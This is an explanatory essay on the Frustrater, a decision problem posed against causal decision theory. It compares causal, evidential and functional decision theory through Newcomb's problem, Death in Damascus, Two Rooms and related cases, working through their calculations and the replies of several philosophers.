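# The Frustrater: a decision problem aimed at causal decision theory

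## The case, and why causal decision theory never picks the envelope

The Frustrater is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. A predictor who wants to thwart the agent has divided $100 between two closed boxes so that whichever box she takes is probably empty. She may instead take an envelope that certainly holds $40. The philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells presented the case in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019) as a counterexample to causal decision theory (CDT), one of the two leading accounts of rational choice. CDT never recommends the envelope, but Spencer and Wells hold that a rational agent has to take it.

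The case descends from an older puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, and the rival theories are easiest to understand through that puzzle.

### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take both. She knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the box. Neal (2026) remarks in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that after 57 years of debate there is still no consensus on what she should do.

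The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so usually find a million dollars in it, while people who take both boxes usually leave with $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the million is already there or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. Taking both boxes therefore *causally dominates* taking one, which means that it pays more in every state that the agent cannot influence.

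Each argument goes with a general theory. Both theories tell the agent to calculate an expected value for every option, and they disagree about which probabilities belong in the calculation. Let a *dependency hypothesis*, k, be a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her choice. Two of these matter in Newcomb's problem, one for a full opaque box and one for an empty box. Let C be her credences (her degrees of belief), and let u(ak) be the value of the outcome if she chooses option a and k is true. The two quantities, as Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, defines them, are:

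U(a) = Σₖ C(k) u(ak)

V(a) = Σₖ C(k|a) u(ak)

CDT is the view that a rational agent maximizes U, and evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she maximizes V. Spencer and Wells, in their joint paper, call these quantities c-expected value and e-expected value. The only difference is that U uses her current credence in k, while V uses her credence in k on the supposition that she chooses a.

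Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*. Then the V-value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the V-value of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one box. To calculate U, let p be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. The U-value of taking one box is $1,000,000p and the U-value of taking both is $1,000,000p + $1,000, so CDT recommends both whatever p is. EDT recommends one box, and so conflicts with CDT, whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

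Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). They hold that an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or models it, including inside a predictor. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other to display 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, yet it makes no sense to imagine only one of them giving a different answer. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has in effect a model of the agent, so when she imagines her procedure returning "one box", she imagines the prediction changing to match. One-boxing is again worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes one box.

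Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between FDT and EDT with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Standard EDT advises against smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both permit it, since a lesion contains no model of anyone's decision. FDT's drawback is that it requires the agent to reason about what would be true if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

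### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT at least gives steady advice. An agent who becomes sure that she will take both boxes also becomes sure that the opaque box is empty, and taking both is still better by $1,000. CDT's advice is not steady in a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, which Armendt quotes in full in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him the next day. Death's appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, names the city where he will look for each victim. The man can stay or ride to Aleppo, and he dies if he is in the city written in the book.

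Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, gives survival a value of 100 and death a value of 0. The U-value of staying is then 100 times the man's credence that the book names Aleppo, and the U-value of fleeing is 100 times his credence that it names Damascus. If he starts out 70 per cent confident that it names Damascus, fleeing is worth 70 to him and staying 30, so he decides to flee. But the book is based on reliable predictions, so his decision is evidence about which city it names. He now thinks it probably names Aleppo, and staying looks better. If he then decides to stay, the same reasoning makes fleeing look better.

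An option is *ratifiable* if it maximizes U on the supposition that the agent chooses it. A decision problem is *unstable* when no option that maximizes U is ratifiable. Death in Damascus is the standard example, since neither city is ratifiable. Some defenders of CDT reply that the man should keep updating his beliefs to reflect his changing inclinations until they settle. They settle at even odds, where each city has a U-value of 50 and he has no reason to prefer either. Under EDT, if the book is infallible, both cities have a V-value of 0, so the man should be indifferent from the start.

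CDT and EDT therefore give much the same practical advice in Damascus, so the story is a poor test of which theory is right. That changes once there is a safe third option.

### The Frustrater and its arithmetic

The agent in the Frustrater must take exactly one of box A, box B or the envelope. The envelope contains $40, and the boxes together contain $100. A reliable predictor who seeks to frustrate her predicted her choice yesterday and distributed the $100 accordingly. If the prediction was box A, the $100 is in box B. If the prediction was box B, the $100 is in box A. If the prediction was the envelope, each box contains $50. The agent knows all of this.

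| | Predicted: box A | Predicted: box B | Predicted: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Takes box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Takes the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells name three earlier challenges to CDT as their inspiration. Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) changes Newcomb's problem so that the agent does not know whether the predictor has already moved or will wait to see her choice. Andy Egan's 2007 cases include one about a woman who wants to shoot her rival and knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Spencer and Wells single out Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) as the main influence. Ahmed's case is a version of Death in Damascus in which the agent can pay for a coin toss that Death cannot foresee.

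The proof that CDT rejects the envelope takes three lines. Let p, q and r be the agent's credences that the predictor foresaw box A, box B and the envelope, so that p + q + r = 1. Then:

U(A) = 100q + 50r

U(B) = 100p + 50r

U(A) + U(B) = 100(p + q + r) = 100

Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, the U-values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has a U-value of $50 or more. That is higher than the envelope's U-value of $40, and it would still be higher if the envelope contained $49.99.

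The predictor's reliability does not affect this calculation, which depends only on the boxes holding $100 between them and the agent's choice being unable to move the money. Nor does the argument rely on dominance. Neither box beats the envelope in every column of the table, since each box is empty in one of them. In Newcomb's problem the agent can tell, without any view about the prediction, that taking both boxes is better than taking one, whereas in the Frustrater she can tell only that at least one box has a higher expected value than the envelope, and which box that is depends on her credences.

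The proof assumes that the agent values dollars linearly, so that $100 is worth twice as much to her as $50. For someone who cared much less about the second $50 than the first, an even chance of $100 might be worth less than a sure $40. Treating the figures as units of value instead of money fixes this, but the proof still assumes that she is neutral about risk in those units. Solomon shows that a version of CDT that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can recommend the envelope at some credences.

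The man in Damascus reaches his even odds by thinking for longer, but a CDT agent can't reach the envelope that way. Leaning towards either box makes the other look better, while leaning towards the envelope makes both boxes look better than it. Solomon points out that repeated deliberation therefore drives her credence in taking the envelope down to zero. She ends up balanced between the boxes, valuing each at $50, while knowing that the one she takes will very probably be empty.

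EDT takes that last piece of knowledge into account. Suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time whichever option the agent takes, with the errors split evenly between the other two predictions. If she takes box A, there is a 90 per cent chance that it is empty, a 5 per cent chance that it holds $100 and a 5 per cent chance that it holds $50:

V(A) = 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50

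Box B has the same V-value by symmetry, and the envelope is worth $40. EDT recommends the envelope by a wide margin.

The predictor need not be very good for the envelope to have the higher V-value. If the predictor has reliability R and its errors are split evenly between the other two options, each box has a V-value of $75(1 − R). This is less than the envelope's $40 whenever R is greater than 7/15, or about 47 per cent. Random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. If the predictor's only mistake were to confuse one box with the other, a box would be worth $100(1 − R), and R would have to exceed 60 per cent.

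Yudkowsky and Soares wrote two years before the Frustrater appeared, so one has to derive FDT's verdict from the theory's definition. The agent considers each possible output of her decision procedure. If the output is "box A", there is a 90 per cent probability that the predictor's model of her also returns "box A" and the money is in box B. The expected value of that output is $7.50. The output "box B" has the same value and "envelope" is worth $40, so she takes the envelope.

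This derivation requires the prediction to depend on the agent's way of deciding. Levinstein and Soares (2020) show why in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knew this would treat the prediction as independent of her reasoning and take both boxes. Likewise, a Frustrater who relied on eye colour would give an FDT agent no reason to take the envelope. The argument from the $100 sum would apply to her just as it does to a follower of CDT.

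Of the cases Levinstein and Soares work through, Death on Olympus is the closest to the Frustrater. A traveller can stay in Damascus, flee to Aleppo or make an expensive climb up Mount Olympus, and Death has predicted where the traveller will be. Dying in either city is worth $0, and surviving in either is worth $1,000. Dying on Olympus is worth $500, because it includes a conversation with the gods, but surviving there is worth −$1. FDT recommends the climb for the same reason it recommends the envelope. Death will be waiting wherever the traveller goes, and Olympus is the best place to meet him. CDT forbids the climb. The Frustrater is the gentler challenge to causal thinking, because neither box dominates the envelope, whereas each city causally dominates Olympus.

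### Regret, coins and commuters

It would be tempting to conclude that the envelope is the stable choice and the boxes are the unstable ones. In fact the envelope isn't ratifiable either. An agent who supposes that she will take it should think that the predictor probably foresaw this and put $50 in each box. With the 90 per cent predictor, these are the amounts she should expect on each supposition:

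| Supposing that she takes | Expected in box A | Expected in box B | In the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $7.50 | $92.50 | $40 |
| Box B | $92.50 | $7.50 | $40 |
| The envelope | $50 | $50 | $40 |

In every row, another option looks better than the one she is taking, so the Frustrater is an unstable problem and she can expect to regret any choice. The regrets are very unequal, though. She should expect to be $85 short of the best alternative if she takes a box, and $10 short if she takes the envelope. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, assume a perfect predictor and compare each box directly with the envelope. Someone who takes a box gets $40 less than the envelope would have paid, and someone who takes the envelope gets $10 less than either box would have.

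The agent could avoid the problem by tossing a coin to choose between the boxes. However the predictor divided the $100, a fair toss that the predictor could not foresee would pay $50 on average, and followers of every theory would prefer it to the envelope. Spencer and Wells therefore rule it out, suggesting that the agent may be unable to randomize, or that the Frustrater may be very good at detecting people who do and punish them severely. Armendt, discussing the same move in Death in Damascus, calls such a ban a restrictive constraint from outside. But he also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it, and that warning seems the better guide here. People do sometimes have to choose without a usable coin, and a theory of rational choice should give sensible recommendations in those cases.

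Another possible defence of CDT splits the decision in two. The agent first chooses whether to take the envelope or give it up, and if she gives it up, she then chooses a box. Spencer and Wells observe that CDT now recommends the envelope, since an agent who gives it up can foresee picking a box that is probably empty. They don't think this saves CDT, because the two-step problem is a different problem, the Frustrater might punish people who approach the choice in this way, and some other counterexamples, such as Egan's, don't divide into steps. The defence is also weaker than their remark suggests. With a nearly perfect predictor, giving up the envelope has a U-value of roughly $50 multiplied by the agent's credence that the predictor foresaw her taking it. Once that credence passes 80 per cent, giving up the envelope is worth more than $40, so CDT tells an agent who is confident that she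 will take the envelope to give it up.

Spencer and Wells also argue that the structure occurs in ordinary life. A commuter wants to get home quickly and can take highway A, highway B or a ferry. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower, but which one is faster varies. The commuter believes that commuters think alike. If she finds herself choosing highway A, the others probably are too, which would leave highway B clear.

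The example needs no mysterious predictor, but the numbers as described don't quite reproduce the Frustrater. If the good highway saves only a little time and the bad one loses a lot, a CDT commuter who thinks the two equally likely to be clear will take the ferry. The clear highway must save more time than the jammed one loses. Suppose the ferry takes 60 minutes, the clear highway 25 and the jammed one 85. The expected times for the two highways always add up to 110 minutes, so at least one of them is 55 minutes or less, and CDT never recommends the ferry. Yet a commuter who is 90 per cent sure that the others will follow her reasoning should expect to spend 79 minutes on whichever highway she picks.

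## Judgements about the case, and Spencer's argument from a principle

The simplest argument against CDT from the Frustrater is Spencer and Wells's claim that a rational agent plainly has to take the envelope. Borchert (2023) defends CDT against the case in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, but still finds it compelling that taking the envelope is at least permissible. These are the judgements of a few philosophers, not survey results, and Spencer admits in *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021) that some people remain unconvinced.

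### Letting deliberation run

Causalists, the defenders of CDT, already answered cases like Death in Damascus by saying that an agent should keep deliberating until her beliefs settle into an equilibrium. As Armendt explains, the philosopher James Joyce bases this on the principle that an agent should use all the free information that bears on her choice, including information about her own changing inclinations. Armendt's own, looser view is that CDT gives the right advice for whatever beliefs the agent has at the moment, and an agent who has to stop deliberating early can act on that advice. If she reaches an equilibrium, both philosophers tell her to pick any of the options tied for best.

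In the Frustrater, at least one box always has a higher U-value than the envelope. Suppose an agent starts out 80 per cent confident that she will take the envelope, with 10 per cent for each box, and the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two options. She should then be 73 per cent confident that it predicted the envelope, with 13.5 per cent for each box. Each box has a U-value of $13.50 + $36.50 = $50, against $40 for the envelope, so she becomes less inclined to take the envelope. She then repeats the calculation until her credence in taking it is zero.

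Armendt also suggests why judgements about unstable problems might mislead. In Egan's case of the woman who wants to shoot her rival, most people think she shouldn't shoot. Armendt thinks they take one step of deliberation (she prefers to shoot, so she probably has the lesion and would miss) and then stop. One more step would make shooting attractive again, because someone who refrains probably has no lesion. This diagnosis is plausible for Egan's case, but stopping too early can't explain why the envelope looks right, because CDT doesn't favour the envelope at any stage of deliberation.

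### Is the envelope just the cautious choice?

Solomon argues in a January 2025 preprint that people who favour the envelope are risk-averse. The argument uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule for risk-averse agents, which ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. The rule starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the increase in value from each outcome to the next, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better of the two. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², improbable gains count for less.

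Suppose that the agent's credences are 0.25 that the predictor foresaw box A, 0.25 that it foresaw box B and 0.5 that it foresaw the envelope. Box A then has a 0.75 probability of holding at least $50 and a 0.25 probability of holding $100. With r(p) = p²:

Value of box A = 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

Box B has the same value and the envelope is worth 40, so she takes the envelope. She decides using only her present credences about the prediction, as CDT requires.

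Solomon points out that such preferences were a problem for expected utility long before the Frustrater. In a puzzle that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer one unit of value for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of two units, an 89 per cent chance of one and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of two units to an 11 per cent chance of one. No risk-neutral theory allows both preferences. Solomon doesn't say whether they are rational. If they are, causalists can adopt Buchak's rule and accept the envelope, and if they aren't, causalists can dismiss the judgement about the envelope as the same mistake.

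The rule also changes where deliberation ends. As a risk-averse agent becomes surer that she will take a box, the boxes look riskier and the envelope becomes more attractive, but as she becomes surer that she will take the envelope, she expects to find $50 in each box, which makes the boxes more attractive. With the 90 per cent predictor and r(p) = p², Solomon finds an equilibrium at which the agent's credence that she will take the envelope is about 0.85, with about 0.07 for each box. She is then indifferent between all three options, so the envelope is permissible but not required. Solomon replies that anyone who thinks the envelope is required whatever the agent's attitude to risk must appeal to how badly box-takers can expect to do, and that causalists have already rejected this kind of reasoning.

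Changing the amounts gives a better test of whether caution explains the judgement. Let e be the agent's credence that the predictor foresaw the envelope. If she thinks the two boxes equally likely to have been foreseen, Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² values each box at 25(1 + e²). If she thinks one box more likely than the other to have been foreseen, the better box is worth more. So at least one box is always worth $25 or more, and an agent with this risk function will reject an envelope containing $20 whatever she believes about the prediction. EDT still favours the envelope, because with the 90 per cent predictor, whichever box she takes has a V-value of $7.50.

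Borchert and Spencer describe a case with the same proportions, in which the boxes hold $200 between them and the envelope still holds $40. They say that doubling the money in the boxes doesn't weaken the intuition in favour of the envelope. Solomon could assume a more cautious agent, but that agent would take a $10 envelope in the original case only if she valued a fair coin toss for $100 at no more than $10. It seems unlikely that everyone who favours the envelope is that cautious. Caution may well add to the appeal of a sure $40, but it probably doesn't fully explain it.

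### Dicing with Death

Joyce and Solomon disagree about whether the Frustrater is a new problem. According to Solomon, Joyce treats it as equivalent to Dicing with Death, Ahmed's story in which the man in Damascus can pay for a coin toss that Death can't foresee. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu gives survival a value of 10 and sets a small fee for the toss. The U-values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one has a U-value of 5 or more, while the toss is worth 5 minus the fee. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the toss. If Death is right 90 per cent of the time, each city has a V-value of 1, so EDT recommends paying.

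Ahmed thinks it obvious that the man should pay. Joyce disagrees, in a 2018 passage that *Frustration and Delay* quotes. He argues that a man who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city already gives himself an even chance of surviving wherever he goes, so buying the toss would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have".

Solomon accepts something like this answer for the coin but denies that the two cases are equivalent. The toss leaves the man with an even chance of dying and only replaces his uncertainty about what is in Death's book with uncertainty about how a coin will land. The envelope removes the uncertainty, so a risk-averse causalist has a reason to take it but no reason to buy the toss. Solomon counts this in favour of the risk-aversion account, since an account that explained away every counterexample would be suspicious.

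Joyce is right about the arithmetic, which is the same in both cases, and Solomon is right that only the envelope is safe. But many people who like the envelope also like the coin, perhaps for the same reason, which is that whichever box or city they pick by themselves will probably be the wrong one. Risk-aversion can't explain the coin's appeal, so causalists who rely on it need some other reason to dismiss the coin. Lu offers one, arguing that once the story explains how Death can predict people so well, as it must, it is no longer clear that the man should pay. This objection is weaker against the Frustrater, where the third option is an ordinary envelope of money.

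### An agent with no precise credence

All these calculations assume that the agent has a definite credence about where the money is. Borchert argues that the agent's evidence may not justify one. In an example from Scott Sturgeon, a box of coloured balls contains exactly three blue ones, one of which has a red spot. If someone draws a ball and it is blue, the probability that it has a red spot is one third. But if we don't know the ball's colour, we have too little information to say how probable a red spot is.

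Borchert thinks the Frustrater is similar. The agent can infer from the predictor's track record how likely box A is to be empty if she takes it, but not how likely it is that the predictor expected her to take it. EDT requires only the first probability, but CDT requires the second, and without it the boxes have no U-values. CDT then makes no recommendation, so it doesn't reject the envelope.

A natural objection is that one of the boxes would beat the envelope whatever credence the agent had. Borchert replies that this doesn't count against the envelope, since it isn't always the same box. In an example from Spencer and Wells, a middle box contains $9, and of the two outer boxes, one contains $10 and the other nothing. One of the outer boxes is certainly better than the middle one, but an agent who doesn't know which should take the $9.

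Borchert challenges critics of CDT to describe a version of the Frustrater in which precise credences are justified and stable and the envelope is still the only rational choice. Ordinary evidence doesn't meet this challenge, because if a friend has peeked and seen that one box is empty, the agent should take the other. Joyce's equilibrium is a better candidate, because an agent who expects to take each box with equal probability can have stable, equal credences about where the money is. Borchert objects that her credence about the money would then rest on her credence about her own choice, and that "I will probably take this box, so I should take the other" is bad reasoning. Borchert admits that this objection isn't decisive. But causalists can't use both defences, because if Joyce is right about where deliberation ends, the agent has the credences CDT requires, and according to CDT she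 should take a box.

If CDT gives no recommendation, the agent needs another rule. Borchert discusses Γ-Maximin, which picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest across all the probability assignments the evidence allows. If the evidence allows a wide enough range, the lowest value for each box is close to $0, so the envelope wins even with only $20 in it. But the rule would also pick the envelope if there were no predictor and the agent had no idea how someone had divided the $100, and Borchert thinks any of the three options would be reasonable in that situation. Γ-Maximin therefore gives the answer Spencer and Wells want, but its recommendation doesn't depend on the predictor, which is what made the envelope attractive. Another rule, Isaac Levi's E-Admissibility, permits only options that maximize expected value on at least one of the allowed assignments, so it forbids the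 envelope.

### The Guaranteed Principle and Two Rooms

Spencer (2021) tries to avoid this clash of judgements by arguing from a general principle. A decision *guarantees* $n if there is a particular option that the agent knows would yield $n. It *forces* $n if she knows that every option would yield $n. According to the *Guaranteed Principle*, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees $n to one that forces a smaller sum.

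The motivation is that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. If a table holds only an envelope containing $40, adding two boxes shouldn't make the table less attractive, since the agent can ignore them. The envelope alone is better than being forced to take $35, so the envelope with the boxes must be too. Spencer restricts the principle to perfectly rational agents, because someone with a lesion that made them pick the worst available option would be wise to prefer fewer options.

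Spencer then adds a stage to the Frustrater. In *Two Rooms*, the agent must enter Room 1, where she gets $35, or Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater. Room 2 guarantees $40, so under the principle she should prefer it.

An agent who knows that she always follows CDT prefers Room 1. She knows that in Room 2 she would take a box, and from outside the room she can't yet choose which. Joyce explains, in another passage from *Frustration and Delay*, that CDT treats future acts "not as current options, but as potential outcomes". She therefore predicts her later choice as she would predict anyone else's, and takes into account that the Frustrater has probably predicted it too. In Spencer's milder example, she thinks she would find the $100 only 20 per cent of the time when it is all in one box:

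| Where the money is | Her credence | What she expects to get | Contribution to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in box A | 0.4 | $20 | $8 |
| $100 in box B | 0.4 | $20 | $8 |
| $50 in each box | 0.2 | $50 | $10 |

Room 2 has a U-value of $26, so the agent takes the $35. If the Frustrater is almost perfect, the agent is nearly certain that one box holds the whole $100 and that she would take the other, so the U-value of Room 2 falls to about $0. But if she went in, she would value at least one of the boxes at $50 or more.

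Spencer doesn't blame her for choosing Room 1, since $35 is better than an empty box. In Spencer's view her mistake is to be the kind of agent who would take a box in Room 2. A perfectly rational agent never has to protect herself from her own future choices. (Such an agent is also open to exploitation by a sequence of offers, but Spencer doesn't rest the argument on that.)

A determined causalist can reject the principle. If taking a box is rational, then a perfectly rational agent can foresee that having the boxes available will cost her money, so she has a reason to want fewer options. The principle therefore isn't neutral between causalists and their opponents. But rejecting it is more awkward than rejecting a judgement about the envelope. The causalist has to say that the agent would choose rationally in Room 2 but should still accept $5 less than the envelope contains to avoid making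 that choice. It is also hard, as Solomon concedes, to attribute the judgement against Room 1 to caution, since the $35 and the $40 are both certain.

### Ways out of Two Rooms

One reply concerns how CDT calculates U. Some versions use *imaging*, in which the agent takes each way the world might be and shifts her credence to the most similar world where she chooses the option in question. Spencer's calculation follows David Lewis in dividing the shifted credence between the boxes according to how likely she was to take each. An editor suggested to Spencer that one might divide it equally instead. Imagining a visit to Room 2 would then be like imagining a coin toss between the boxes, worth $50. Only her credence in choosing Room 1 gets shifted in this way, however. To the extent that she already expects to enter Room 2, she still expects an empty box. If c is her credence that she will enter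 Room 2, and the Frustrater is almost perfect, then:

U(Room 2) ≈ 50(1 − c)

This equals $35 when c is 0.3. At that point she is indifferent between the rooms, but the Guaranteed Principle requires her to strictly prefer Room 2, so she still violates it, though less severely.

In 2022, Gerard Rothfus proposed a different repair, a plan-based CDT that values present and future acts in the same way. Spencer's paper had already considered how this might work. The agent compares whole plans, such as "enter Room 2 and take box A". The U-values of the two plans that end with a box add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and she prefers Room 2. Spencer objects that she can't choose a whole plan at the door, only a room. Rothfus shows that valuing present and future acts alike satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms but not in every problem. Its success here is also somewhat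 unsatisfying, because an agent who enters Room 2 in order to take a box will probably leave with nothing, whereas the ordinary follower of CDT gets $35.

Solomon replies that a risk-averse causalist expects to take the envelope, and so values Room 2 at $40. The equilibrium described above doesn't support this, because in it she is only 85 per cent confident that she will take the envelope, and she can expect $7.50 if she takes a box. If those credences are her real expectations about what she will do, Room 2 has an ordinary expected value of about $35.20 but is worth only about $30 under her own risk function, so she still takes Room 1. Becoming certain that she will take the envelope wouldn't solve the problem, because she would then be 90 per cent confident that each box held $50, value each box at about $45, and want to switch to a box.

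*Frustration and Delay* describes a related case that needs neither the Guaranteed Principle nor an agent who knows that she follows CDT. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000. The agent can take either box now, or accept $1,000 and wait five minutes before choosing a box. A brain scan has already predicted which box she will take, and the million is in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 has no effect on which box she will take or on where the million is.

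The U-values of taking the boxes now add up to $1,000,000, so at least one is worth $500,000 or more. If the scan is right with probability c, waiting is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − c), which is $101,000 when c is 90 per cent. An agent who follows CDT therefore turns down a free $1,000 whenever c is above 50.1 per cent. A causalist who compared whole plans could accept the money, because taking the $1,000 and then box B is worth $1,000 more than taking box B now.

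## Evidence from winnings, and the Semi-Frustrater

In Newcomb's problem, most people who take one box become millionaires and most people who take both don't. One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis gives the standard reply that two-boxers never had the chance of a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

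Wells gives an example in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that makes this reply more convincing. Suppose an observer fills the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who takes only that box makes $1,000,000 a month, while a green-eyed man who takes both makes $1,000. The blue-eyed man is much richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind every month and gets nothing for it. Wells thinks one-boxers are in the same position, with some feature of their brains in place of blue eyes. In Wells's view, winnings are evidence of good decisions only if everyone had an equal opportunity to win.

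In the Frustrater, the room holds $140 whatever the prediction, with $100 in the boxes and $40 in the envelope. If the predictor is nearly perfect, people who take a box leave with almost nothing, while people who take the envelope get $40. The box-takers' low winnings therefore can't be explained by there being less money in the room.

### Two buttons and two hands

Spencer and Wells make this argument about a variant of their case, the Semi-Frustrater. An agent must press a white button or a black button, using either hand, and she receives what is in the box of that colour. The Semi-Frustrater predicted which button she would press, put $100 in the box of the other colour, and left the matching box empty. She gets a $5 bonus for using her right hand. The Semi-Frustrater scanned only half of her brain, and is 90 per cent reliable about right-handed presses and 50 per cent reliable about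 left-handed ones.

| | $100 in white box | $100 in black box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 | $15 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 | $15 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 | $50 |

Pressing with the right hand wins the money 10 per cent of the time, so it pays 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15 on average. Pressing with the left hand wins it half the time and pays $50 on average.

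Yet pressing a button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, wherever the money is. The agent can't move the money, so each right-handed press causally dominates the left-handed press of the same button. CDT therefore always tells her to use her right hand. Spencer and Wells think she is rationally required to use her left, and conclude that choosing a causally dominated option can be rational.

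This conclusion is more radical than the one Spencer and Wells draw from the Frustrater, where no option dominates the envelope. The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem assumes that one should never choose a dominated option, and game theory textbooks teach the same rule. Spencer and Wells still favor taking both boxes. They point out that a weaker rule still holds, at least for an agent who knows her own mind and reasons perfectly: if one option causally dominates *all* the others, she should choose it. This rule supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so dominates the only alternative. In the Semi-Frustrater, neither right-handed press dominates the other, so the weaker rule doesn't apply.

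Spencer and Wells also deny that they are repeating the one-boxers' argument. One-boxers usually choose in rooms containing over a million dollars, and two-boxers in rooms containing $1,000. In the Semi-Frustrater, every room contains $105, counting the bonus. Spencer and Wells say left-handers end up richer because they choose more rationally.

### Does equal money mean equal opportunity?

An agent can't take all the money in the room, so the total may not be a good measure of her opportunities. An alternative measure is the most she could get from a single option. This makes the box-takers in the Frustrater look worse. With a nearly perfect predictor, a box-taker could almost always have had $100 from the other box, whereas an envelope-taker could usually have had only $50. In the Semi-Frustrater, the most anyone could get is always $105.

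A causalist can object that the location of the money also matters. Wells's own paper defines an agent's circumstances as the dependency hypothesis that is true for her, which is a stricter test than comparing the total money in the room. The Frustrater fails this test, since envelope-takers usually face $50 in each box and box-takers usually face $100 in one. The Semi-Frustrater does better, because if right-handers press each button equally often, the money is in the white box half the time for them, as it is for left-handers. But for right-handers it is usually in whichever box they don't open. A right-hander who presses white and gets $5 would have got nothing by pressing white with her left hand. So I don't think the equal totals settle the matter. They rule out one explanation of why right-handers end up poorer, but a causalist can still say that the Semi-Frustrater hid the money from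 them.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* offers causalists another way to measure success. In this dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer eventually decides to count the wealth that choices create and ignore what the predictor provides. To compare two options, one works out how much more money, on average, the people who chose each option would have received from the other in the situations they actually faced, and prefers the option with the smaller loss. By this measure, one-boxers lose $1,000 each time and two-boxers lose nothing.

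The person who ends up richer doesn't always do better on Gallow's measure. In one of the dialogue's games, envelope Y holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if a 90 per cent reliable predictor predicted Y and nothing if it predicted X. People who take X average $10, which is $10 less than they would have got from Y. People who take Y get $20, but they would have averaged $90 from X, which is $70 more. The two-boxer in the dialogue therefore takes X and accepts ending up poorer.

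Gallow states the measure for two options, but it extends naturally to more if we compare each option with its best alternative. A right-handed press in the Semi-Frustrater then loses $80, because a right-handed press of the other button would have averaged $95 instead of $15. A left-handed press loses only $5. In the Frustrater, with the 90 per cent predictor, the losses are $85 for a box and $10 for the envelope. A causalist could therefore favour the left hand and the envelope while still taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, without appealing to total winnings.

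Supporters of EDT and FDT can fairly ask why winnings should count as evidence in the Semi-Frustrater but not in Newcomb's problem. In both cases, the agent's choice is only evidence of what a predictor did yesterday. Using her left hand doesn't cause the money to be in the box she opens, just as taking one box doesn't cause the million to be there. Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by the utility their followers achieve. By that standard they count one-boxing as a success, and they would count the left-handers' $50 as one too. Spencer and Wells can point to the unequal rooms, and they think a deeper difference is that an agent can knowingly follow CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. But someone who relies only on winnings in the Semi-Frustrater has no obvious reason to reject them as evidence in Newcomb's problem.

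Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that two-boxers may have had a chance to win $1,000,000 after all. In his example, Jones can press button M or button O. A certain brain pattern always occurs shortly before someone decides to press M. If a chip in Jones's brain detects the pattern, an onlooker called Black sets a machine to pay Jones $1,000,000 whichever button he presses. Pressing O adds $1,000 to whatever Black has arranged. Jones never shows the pattern, presses O and gets $1,000.

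Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press M. Black had made sure that Jones had no opportunity to press M *without* getting a million, so Jones had an opportunity to get a million. The argument borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's stories about free will, in which someone who stands ready to block a choice removes the opportunity to make it, even if he never has to act. The argument is aimed only at people who accept that view of the stories. They could reply that without the pattern Jones couldn't have pressed M either, but then it is hard to see what choice he had, or why he deserves credit for making it well.

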